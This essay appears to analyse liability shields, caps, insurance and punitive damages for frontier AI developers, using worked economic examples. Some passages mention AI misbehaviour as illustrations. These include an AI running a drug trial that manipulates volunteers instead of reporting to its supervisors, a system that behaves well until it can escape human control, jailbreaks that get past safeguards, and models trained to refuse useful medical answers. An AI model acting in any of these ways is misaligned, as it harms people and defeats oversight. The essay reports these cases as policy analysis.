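# Liability Safe Harbours for Frontier AI Developers and the Market-Failure Case for Them

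## What a liability safe harbour would protect AI developers from

A liability safe harbour is a law that reduces what a company can owe for harm, provided the company meets stated conditions. It is one kind of liability shield, the wider term for any law that reduces liability. Proposals to give a safe harbour to frontier AI developers, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models, mainly concern tort liability. This is the duty to pay damages to someone one has wrongfully harmed, which civil courts enforce and which does not depend on a contract. A shield moves the cost of harm from the developer to the injured person or the taxpayer, which raises the question of what problem it would solve.

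### What an injured party has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and disable them. The attack ruins some of the machines, surgeons cancel operations, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The hospital and the patient's family can't get compensation from the criminal, so they seek it from the company that built the model.

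People harmed by an AI system do not need an AI statute to sue. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law that judges make case by case, and it applies unless a statute overrides it. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no statute exempts software. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites, covers content their users post and does not mention software in general.

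The most likely claim is negligence, which requires proof that the defendant took less than reasonable care. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The hospital has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage. The developer could contest most of these points.

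The general rule on duty favours the hospital. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. But courts often narrow this duty when someone else committed the immediate wrong. They have ruled that car dealers need not check whether buyers hold a driving licence, and some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse. States could divide over AI misuse as they have over guns. The duty also depends on the kind of loss. The patient's death is a physical injury and the ruined machines are property damage, but a caterer who loses a month's sales while the hospital is shut has lost only money, and negligence law recognises a duty to prevent purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

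Courts treat violating a safety statute, or departing from the industry's own standards, as strong evidence that a defendant breached its duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case similar to the hospital's, in which a company releases a model without checking its potential for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards, and a bad actor uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They think the company could plausibly be held liable. A developer that had tested the model, blocked hacking requests and monitored for abuse might well win, even though the attack succeeded.

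In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether a developer followed established safety practice, but not whether it should have built a model with dangerous abilities in the first place. He compares this to how courts treat car accidents. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

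The hospital's case is probably weakest on causation. It must show that this particular model enabled the attack. If the criminal used the model through the developer's own servers, usage logs may prove it. But if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the criminal could have run a private copy and left no record. Ramakrishnan observes that this burden of proof gives developers a perverse reason to prefer publishing weights, the riskier form of release. The hospital must also connect the attack to the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped some safety tests, the hospital has to show that those tests would have led the developer to withhold or repair the model.

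Courts sometimes relax this burden when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

The developer will also argue that the criminal caused the harm. Under the modern rule, this works only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which developers' own warnings make hard to argue. Anthropic, for example, delayed the public release of a model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. A developer could still plead that the criminal had "jailbroken" the model, or tricked it past its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that defence only against sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise weak safeguards could help a firm escape liability. If the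 hospital had left known security holes open, a court could also reduce its award or refuse one. Few statutes settle how to divide fault along the AI supply chain. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that splits it between developers and deployers by relative fault, but only in certain discrimination suits.

A product liability claim would focus on the model itself rather than the company's conduct. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the standard American test, under which a product is defective if it has a manufacturing defect, a defective design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. The hospital would argue that a model without working safeguards has a defective design. But it would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product and not a service, which American law has not settled. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida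 let a product claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies because the claim concerned design defects and not expressive content, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The European Union's product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

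Winning that argument would give the hospital only a limited advantage. A common test for defective design weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, much as a negligence court would, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. Product liability also covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so the hospital would still have to prove negligence if the criminal had stolen the model from the developer's servers.

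Full strict liability requires no proof of fault. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the injuries that follow, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would extend this rule to frontier AI, so the hospital would have to prove only causation and loss. Courts are unlikely to do this without legislation, because they rarely add to the list of "abnormally dangerous" activities and have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone can separate abnormally dangerous models from the rest. A model that can attack a hospital on its own looks abnormally dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in code also helps the people defending the hospital.

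So developers can already be held liable, but only in some cases, and mostly when they were careless. In principle, a developer that took reasonable care owes the hospital nothing under negligence, so a shield against negligence claims benefits firms that fell short of that standard. Careful firms gain from it only to the extent that courts make mistakes or that lawsuits are expensive even for the side that wins.

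### Customers and third parties

Suppose a second hospital buys a model from the same developer to draft discharge letters, and the model garbles them. As a customer, this hospital could have asked for a warranty, a lower price or a promise of compensation before signing, and it can move to a competitor afterwards. These remedies are imperfect, especially when switching is costly or the harm is hard to detect, but they give the developer a reason to take care that does not depend on tort law.

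The hospital that the criminal attacked may never have dealt with the developer. As third parties, the hospital and its patients cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere, and they had no contract through which to ask for better safeguards. The developer and its users gain from the model, while third parties bear part of the risk. Weil calls this a classic market failure and expects developers to spend too little on safety unless the law intervenes.

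Developers and business customers can already limit liability between themselves by contract. Some legislators think such limits go too far, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". A statutory shield matters most for third-party claims, because a developer cannot contract with everyone its model might injure. The shield therefore removes legal protection from people who cannot protect themselves through the market.

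### Five forms of protection and a $10 billion loss

In a larger version of this example, the attack spreads from one hospital to hundreds and causes $10 billion in losses. A court finds the developer negligent and liable for the full amount, and the developer has the money to pay. The table shows who would bear the loss under each form of protection. The $1 billion thresholds are hypothetical.

| Protection | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Victims go without |
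|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Full immunity | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |
| Cap of $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $9 billion |
| Conditional safe harbour giving immunity, conditions met | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |
| The same safe harbour, conditions not met | $10 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Government indemnity above $1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
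| Relief from regulators' penalties | $10 billion, but no fine | nothing, though the state loses the fine | nothing |

Immunity bars a claim altogether, whereas a liability cap limits the total damages for one event. For victims, a safe harbour has the same effect as immunity when the developer qualifies, so its value depends on its conditions. The public gets something for the compensation it gives up if those conditions would have stopped many attacks like the one that harmed them, but very little if developers only have to publish a safety plan. A safe harbour would also reverse the current default, under which, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

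Of these shields against private claims, only an indemnity fully compensates victims, because the government pays what the developer does not. It can also create moral hazard, where developers take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Legislators can combine forms of protection, as American nuclear law does with a liability cap, compulsory insurance and an industry-wide pool. They can also pair protection with a tougher standard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a proposal to hold developers strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, while capping the amount they owe and making them the only party that can be sued.

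A law that waives regulators' fines does not affect the hospital's lawsuit, because a fine punishes a breach of the rules and goes to the state, while damages go to the injured. In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in models, which does not affect the hospital's claim either.

It is generous to assume that the developer can pay. If it had only $3 billion in assets and insurance, victims would be unable to collect the remaining $7 billion even under ordinary tort law. In that case, a $5 billion cap would not reduce what they could collect.

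### When a market failure would justify a shield

A market failure occurs when private decisions leave society worse off than an achievable alternative would, because prices omit some costs, benefits or risks. The hospital's case is an example, because the model's price leaves out the risk to hospitals. Liability helps to correct this failure by making the developer pay for harm. An economic case for reducing that liability has to rest on some other market failure that liability creates or worsens.

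A market-failure case for a safe harbour has to show that a market failure exists, that liability causes or worsens it, and that the safe harbour would correct it at a lower cost than other measures would. That cost includes the losses left with victims and any reduction in the care developers take.

In a hypothetical case, a model would earn its developer $2 billion and give other people $5 billion in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Even with reasonable care, it would cause $3 billion in expected harm, so releasing it would leave society $4 billion better off. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model and so would withhold it, and the argument for a shield passes the first two tests. Under negligence, the rule that clearly applies, a careful developer owes nothing for the $3 billion and releases the model. The argument then fails the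 second test, unless court errors and legal fees would cost the developer its profit. If they would, making litigation cheaper is a narrower remedy than abolishing the claim.

A liability shield can be compared with other measures, though experts are not enthusiastic about them. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 categories of policy. The panel preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and rated mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising. The panel was small and answered in early 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI hacking ability.

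The tests also give different results depending on the shield's purpose. One purpose is to get useful systems deployed. The case for that depends on evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps good models off the market. If that evidence exists, a liability cap or an indemnity could help without conditions attached.

The other purpose is to obtain safety commitments. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this the carrot: developers receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. (The stick is ordinary tort liability, and the net is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault.) The market failure here is that liability can discourage developers from gathering information about their models' dangers. An investigation creates records that a plaintiff can use to prove causation and to claim punitive damages, which courts award to punish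 a defendant who knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of tort law, so the carrot plausibly passes the second test. But he proposes regulation requiring developers to investigate and disclose dangers, which a government could adopt without removing anyone's right to sue.

A further difficulty with trading immunity for commitments is that the government can only offer relief from liability the developer already faces. If the hospital would probably lose its case anyway, immunity from that case is worth little, and a developer will not promise much to get it. If the liability is large enough to secure serious commitments, the victims are giving up claims worth just as much.

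## How liability and a cap on it change a developer's choices

One drawback of a liability shield is that developers may take less care. Economists estimate this effect with a model of accidents developed by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

### The accident model

A developer chooses how much care to take. Call the yearly cost of that care x, and call the chance of a catastrophic accident that year p(x), because it depends on x. Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it. H is the harm an accident would do, in dollars. Society's total cost is

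x + p(x) · H

which is the money spent on care plus the expected harm. This total is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The developer's own cost is

x + p(x) · min(H, A, K)

A is the most the developer can pay, K is the liability cap, and "min" means the smallest of the three amounts. The formula adds a cap to the one in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). A developer that pays for all the harm has the same costs as society, so it chooses the right amount of care out of self-interest.

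If a developer's assets or its liability cap are smaller than the harm an accident would do, the developer spends too little on safety. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the developer can lose only $20 billion. It stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar, although that dollar would still prevent about $5 of expected harm. Under a $5 billion cap, it stops when another dollar would still prevent about $20 of expected harm.

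The formula assumes that liability is strict and that victims always sue, win and collect at no cost. If the developer expected to lose only half of these cases, its expected payments would halve, and so would its financial incentive to take care. Any difficulty in proving that a particular AI model caused the harm therefore weakens that incentive further.

Care is different from the scale of an activity. A motorist takes care by driving slowly and sets the scale by deciding how many miles to drive. For an AI developer, scale means how many models it releases, how capable they are and how many people can use them.

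*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) shows that negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of a risky activity people undertake. Under negligence, a careful motorist owes nothing to an injured pedestrian, so liability gives the motorist no reason to skip a trip of little value. A careful taxi firm does not pay for accidents either, so its fares are too low and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident and raises its fares to cover the cost. Passengers then take only the rides that are worth their full cost, including the risk to pedestrians.

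### A precaution that halves the risk

Suppose a developer's models create a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $300 million a year, such as closer monitoring of users, would halve the risk. This would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, leaving society $200 million a year better off. The developer compares the $300 million with the amount the precaution would save the developer itself.

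| Who decides, and under what rule | Most it can lose | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Yearly saving | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | yes |
| Developer with $20 billion, no cap | $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | no |
| Same developer, $5 billion cap | $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | no |
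| Same developer, with $80 billion of compulsory insurance priced to risk | $80 billion, through premiums | $800 million | $400 million | $400 million | yes |

The $5 billion cap makes no difference to this precaution, because the developer would decline it anyway, but it creates a moral hazard for cheaper ones. If the same reduction in risk cost $60 million a year, a developer with $20 billion at stake would pay for it to save $100 million. Under the cap, the developer would save only $25 million and would decline. Society would then bear an extra $500 million a year in expected harm so that the developer could avoid spending $60 million.

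The cap also affects which models reach the market. With the precaution in place, the model costs society $800 million a year, made up of $300 million for the precaution and $500 million in remaining expected harm. Ignoring uncaptured benefits (gains to people the developer cannot charge), it is worth releasing only if it earns more than that. But without the cap, a developer with $20 billion at stake would skip the precaution and release any model that earned more than $200 million a year. The cap lowers that threshold to $50 million. Releasing a model that earned $300 million a year without the precaution would leave society $700 million a year worse off.

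### The same precaution under negligence

American courts are more likely to apply negligence than strict liability to AI developers. The precaution halves the developer's expected payments under strict liability, but removes them under negligence if courts regard it as reasonable care. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm may therefore take proper care under negligence when it would not under strict liability.

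In the example, a developer needs $60 billion at stake before strict liability makes the $300 million precaution worthwhile, because half a percent of $60 billion is $300 million. Under negligence it needs only $30 billion, because the precaution then removes a 1% chance of losing that amount. A developer with $20 billion to lose would not take the precaution under either rule.

A cap can therefore lead a developer to take too little precaution under negligence too. A developer facing $40 billion in liability would spend $300 million on a precaution that avoids $400 million in expected payments. If a legislature capped liability at $25 billion, the precaution would avoid only $250 million in expected payments, and the developer would drop it.

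Negligence has two weaknesses that offset its stronger incentive. If courts ask only whether a developer followed established practice, as Weil expects, they will not penalise it for omitting a new or unusual precaution. A developer that does take the precaution pays nothing for the remaining $500 million of expected harm, so it has no reason to count that cost when deciding how widely to release a model.

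### Bankruptcy already works as a cap

Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay all the damages a court might order. Even a rich firm is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than its assets would cover. Shavell explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 in liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. He applies the same reasoning to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident there could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

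A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure itself. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. If the AI developer in the example took no precautions, full cover at a fair price would cost it $1 billion a year. Its own expected loss is only $200 million, so four-fifths of the premium would protect other people. Firms can sometimes make the problem worse by moving assets out of reach of the courts, for example by placing a risky business in a subsidiary that owns very little.

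The amount a developer can pay already caps its liability, so a statutory cap changes its behaviour only if it is lower than that amount. For a developer with $100 billion, under strict liability, a $30 billion cap would reduce the yearly saving from the precaution from $500 million to $150 million, and the developer would no longer buy it. A cap by itself therefore weakens incentives only at firms that could pay more than the cap, which are also the firms that liability influences most.

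No firm could pay an unlimited judgment, which is the usual defence of a cap. For the same reason, a cap above the firm's assets does not reduce what the firm would actually pay. A cap low enough to reduce that amount also leads the firm to take less care.

### Raising the limit with compulsory insurance

A cap can strengthen incentives if the law sets it above the developer's assets and requires the developer to insure up to that amount. Trout (2024) proposes an arrangement of this kind for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. With an $80 billion cap and $80 billion of compulsory insurance, a developer with $20 billion in assets pays a premium that reflects the full $80 billion, rather than only the $20 billion it could lose. If the insurer can see that the precaution halves the risk, the fair premium falls from $800 million to $400 million, and the developer gains by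 spending $300 million on the precaution. After an accident, victims can collect up to $80 billion instead of $20 billion.

Without the cap, the developer's own assets would also be at risk for the $20 billion of harm above the insurance. That would bring the total saving to almost $500 million, close to the full benefit to society. The cap therefore leads to slightly less care than unlimited liability with the same insurance would, and the improvement over ordinary bankruptcy comes from the insurance.

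The developer's incentive to take the precaution depends on how much insurance it has. With a $40 billion cap and full insurance up to that cap, the precaution would save the developer $200 million a year, twice what it would save without insurance but still too little to justify spending $300 million. Such a cap would encourage precautions that cost up to $200 million but not more expensive ones.

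All of this depends on the insurer being able to observe how much care the developer takes. If the insurer charged $800 million whether or not the developer took the precaution, the developer would save nothing by taking it. Without insurance, the precaution would at least have saved it $100 million. Shavell also finds a less obvious form of moral hazard when insurance covers only part of the loss. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim will lose everything with or without $500,000 of cover. But if the cover costs $30,000, he has only $170,000 left to lose, and so a little less reason to be careful.

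Even a fixed premium has the advantage of making developers pay for scale. A developer that must pay $800 million a year to keep a model on the market will withdraw one that earns only $300 million. Compulsory insurance can therefore improve decisions about which models to release while making developers less careful with the models they release. Which effect is larger depends on how much a developer's precautions can reduce the risk.

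A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which would not weaken care in this way. However, such a rule excludes firms that could afford the expected harm but not an actual accident. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would willingly have paid $100,000 to cover the risk.

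Shavell concludes in the later paper that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, and that either may be better when they cannot. For firms that endanger third parties, he favours compulsory insurance for the full harm, as long as insurers can observe care and firms can borrow against future profits to pay the premiums. He opposes such requirements where only a firm's own customers are at risk, because customers take the danger into account when deciding what to buy.

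A legislature can also extend liability to a parent company or a lender, which puts more assets at stake. This tends to make the developer more careful if the parent or lender can see what it is doing and insist on precautions.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed the limit of any plausible insurance policy. If it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposes charging developers for these risks earlier, when one of their systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

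Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the problem to its supervisors. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, because a company that released a system capable of this deception also took the risk that the system would do something catastrophic.

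Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. A court would estimate N from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

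Suppose the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Counting each death as a $10 million loss, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss, N, is $1 billion. If the trial injuries come to $50 million, as the developer should have expected, a patient with $5 million in injuries suffered a tenth of the total. She would receive $100 million in punitive damages, or $50 million if her injury were half as closely connected to the catastrophic risk as the average.

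If only one in ten such systems would produce a near miss, the developers whose systems do must pay ten times N, or developers as a group will pay too little. Dividing by the expected harm makes this adjustment. But Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would undercharge for rare near misses.

The award must also be small enough for the developer to pay. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to 10 times if there are 10. Charging a developer that can pay $100 billion for the full $10 trillion catastrophe would take at least 100 near misses per catastrophe. If a $5 billion cap also applied to punitive damages, it would take at least 2,000. His proposal is therefore hard to combine with a low cap. He thinks capping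 liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to reduce catastrophic risk.

Near misses may also be rarest where the danger is greatest. Weil acknowledges that a more sophisticated system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, leaving no earlier harm to sue over. If near misses are unlikely, he thinks governments may need to approve models before release, much as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

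Developers could also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that courts should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is connected to the larger risk. But courts can do this only when someone sues, and nobody can sue if a developer eliminates every small harm and leaves the large risk in place.

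*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises further objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Injuries that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Trout also expects courts to estimate the risk inconsistently and without much of the relevant information. Developers might then consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safeguards.

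Weil proposes using safety tests to address the estimation problem. For each way a system could cause a disaster, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N. Such tests could show that one model is more dangerous than another, but a jury needs an actual probability. In the clinical trial example, changing the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduces the total award from $1 billion to $100 million.

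Trout would have the government indemnify developers against uninsurable losses and charge a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the risk, as estimated in a survey of experts that includes the developers. Developers would know the cost in advance, and the government could charge it without waiting for a near miss. The proposal relies on the same uncertain probabilities as Weil's, but specialists would estimate them regularly instead of a jury estimating them once. Trout accepts that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so for the worst risks the fee would be a tax rather than insurance.

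The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raises a different objection in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. He argues that liability works because it is a price and not a ban. If a railway has to pay for the crops that its sparks set on fire, it can keep running as long as the trains are worth more than the crops. Punitive damages meant to force a company to change its behaviour remove that choice. But Wentworth allows a possible exception where harm is common and few victims bring claims. Weil's proposal rests on a similar gap, since the victims of a catastrophe could not collect. If courts estimated N correctly, the punitive damages would still be a price. The objection becomes much stronger if juries overestimate the risk.

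Weil has continued to promote the idea. The Harvard College (2026) notice for his February 2026 talk lists punitive damages for uninsurable risks, along with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Pressures outside the formula

Developers also have reasons besides lawsuits to be careful, since they could lose customers, staff and investors after an accident. For the developer with $20 billion at stake and no insurance, these losses would have to total another $40 billion before the $300 million precaution was worth buying. A bankrupt company has little reputation left to protect, so this pressure works best against accidents the company would survive.

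Reputation also depends on whether customers can tell careful developers from careless ones. In Shavell's restaurant example, if diners know how common food poisoning is but cannot tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. AI customers may be in a similar position if they know that models can be dangerous but cannot judge how well each developer tests them.

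A regulator could order the developer to take the $300 million precaution, and if it enforced the order, a liability cap would not weaken that safeguard. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a developer that obeys the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill the gap until such regulation exists, whereas Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives tort law the leading role.

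Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it or make particular safeguards a condition of the policy. Trout expects them to monitor AI developers closely but accepts that their usual tools reduce moral hazard without removing it.

The formula also treats the developer as one decision-maker who knows the risk. In practice, managers who own shares may gain a great deal from an early release and can lose no more than their jobs and their shares if the company fails. The threat of prison may influence such managers in a way that the threat of damages does not. Managers may also misjudge p(x). Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious rivals hold back. If a developer believes that the yearly risk is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it will expect a precaution to save a tenth of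 the true amount. Even if it faced unlimited liability and had enough money to pay for all the harm, it would then have reason to spend at most $50 million on a precaution worth $500 million.

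## The market failures offered as grounds for a shield

A liability shield that makes developers less careful could still be worthwhile if it corrected a larger problem. The economic case for such a shield rests on five possible market failures. Each has a more direct remedy that would leave injured people free to sue.

| Possible market failure | What liability may do | Direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
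| Other people receive benefits that the developer cannot charge for | The developer withholds useful models | Subsidy |
| Insurers cannot cover very large losses that strike many customers at once | One accident could bankrupt the developer | Public backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers |
| Courts make mistakes and the rules are unclear | Careful developers pay damages or hold back | Clearer standards |
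| Foreign rivals face less liability | Domestic developers fall behind | Government purchases and research contracts |
| Safety research produces evidence for lawsuits | Developers avoid looking for dangers | Legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain documents out of court |

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

A clinic that uses an AI model to diagnose rare diseases pays the developer a fee, but the patients who recover may gain far more than the developer earns. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes the developer pay all of the product's costs while receiving only some of its benefits. He considers this especially serious for general-purpose models, because they benefit so many people in so many ways.

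The developer in the earlier example, whose models create a 1% yearly risk of a $100 billion attack, can spend $300 million a year on a precaution that lowers the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million. Suppose its system produces $3 billion a year in benefits, of which the developer keeps $700 million. Releasing the system with the precaution would give society a net gain of $2.2 billion a year. But a developer that is strictly liable, and rich enough to pay for all the harm, would lose $100 million a year with the precaution and $300 million without it, so it would withhold the system.

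The table compares several ways of getting the system released. It assumes that the developer can pay for all the harm, and that courts apply negligence without error and treat the precaution as reasonable care.

| Rule | Precaution taken? | Developer's yearly profit | Society's yearly gain | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | system withheld | nothing | nothing | nothing |
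| Strict liability, $20 billion cap | no | $500 million | $2.0 billion | $800 million |
| Strict liability, $70 billion cap | yes | $50 million | $2.2 billion | $150 million |
| Strict liability, $150 million subsidy | yes | $50 million | $2.2 billion | nothing |
| Negligence | yes | $400 million | $2.2 billion | $500 million |
| Negligence, $20 billion cap | no | $500 million | $2.0 billion | $800 million |

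Under strict liability, the $20 billion cap is much better for society than no system at all. But the developer skips the precaution, because taking it would save the developer only $100 million a year. The subsidy does slightly better, because a developer that still pays for all the harm has every reason to take the precaution. The subsidy moves money from taxpayers to the developer, so it reduces society's total gain only by the cost of collecting the tax.

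A cap between $60 billion and $80 billion would achieve the same result. Below $60 billion the precaution is no longer worth buying, and above $80 billion the developer loses money. With a $70 billion cap, the developer earns the same $50 million as it would with the subsidy, but victims bear the $150 million as unpaid losses. Legislators would also need accurate figures for the risk, the harm and the developer's revenue to find this range, whereas any subsidy above $100 million works.

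A cap also encourages developers to release systems that they should not release. If the system's only benefit were the $700 million that the developer earns, a $20 billion cap would still lead the developer to release it without the precaution, and society would lose $300 million a year.

The argument for a shield depends on the developer being both rich and liable even when it is careful. A developer with only $20 billion to lose would release the system even without a cap, because it could not pay more than that. Under a negligence rule, a rich developer releases the system with the precaution. A $20 billion cap would lead the developer to drop the precaution, which would make society worse off.

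The developer must also receive too small a share of the benefits. In this example it keeps 23% and would break even at about 27%. Weil thinks concerns about discouraging innovation are overstated. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers will have strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for its risks.

Shavell and Weil favour combining strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate such a subsidy even for cars, let alone for models with countless unpredictable uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to particular requests. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $1 to the user and earns the developer one cent, but creates five cents of expected liability because a few users will misuse it. A strictly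 liable developer would train the model to refuse, however much the government paid it to keep the model running. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislators are unlikely to create one.

This objection is a good reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, because under negligence a developer would not be liable for answers that were reasonable to give. It is not a good reason for a cap, because the damages for one overdose are far below $20 billion and the cap would therefore not affect the model's answers about medicine. Full immunity would remove the developer's reason to refuse, but it would also protect a developer that carelessly let its model encourage suicide.

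If a subsidy is politically impossible, a cap may still be better than losing a valuable system, which in the example is worth $2 billion a year. But that result holds only under strict liability, which American courts have not generally applied to AI developers.

### Losses that insurers cannot spread or price

Insurance works best when customers face separate risks. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of losing $100 million in a year, it can expect about ten claims, or $1 billion, and will rarely pay more than $2 billion. But if all 1,000 firms rely on the same AI model, a single flaw could affect them all. With such correlated losses, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $100 billion in one year. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but few insurers could keep $100 billion available.

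Insurers also need to estimate how likely a loss is. If they cannot, they may charge very high premiums or refuse cover. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) recalls that by the 1980s uncertainty about liability had caused a panic in the American insurance market. Day-care providers, local governments and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all.

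Ramakrishnan thinks AI misuse may be especially hard to insure because general-purpose models can do so many things. He compares developers to companies that make parts for other firms' products. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable for dangers in the finished product, partly because it doubted that such firms could insure against every unknown hazard.

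But a lack of insurance is a market failure only if someone else could carry the risk at a lower cost. An insurer may refuse to cover a model because it is too dangerous, and that refusal is useful information. Developers can also operate without insurance, because their shareholders can spread their money across many companies and can lose no more than they invested. *Torts v. Technology* (Henderson, 2016) gives this limit on liability as an example of how American law already encourages innovative risk-taking.

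A $20 billion cap would make the developer's share of a $100 billion loss easier to insure, but it would leave the other $80 billion with hospitals and other victims. The victims' insurers would face the same correlated loss and would know less about the model than the developer does.

A shield can also reduce demand for insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. A state could require insurance anyway, but premiums would no longer reflect the full risk, because the insurer would not pay for harm that the law excuses.

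Ramakrishnan describes another danger that arises after an accident. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has caused $100 billion of harm and is waiting for a court to decide what it owes. If it expects to go bankrupt, it has little to lose by rushing out a risky model that might earn enough to save it. A $10 billion cap on its liability would reduce this temptation by letting it survive, but the cap would also have given it less reason to prevent the first accident.

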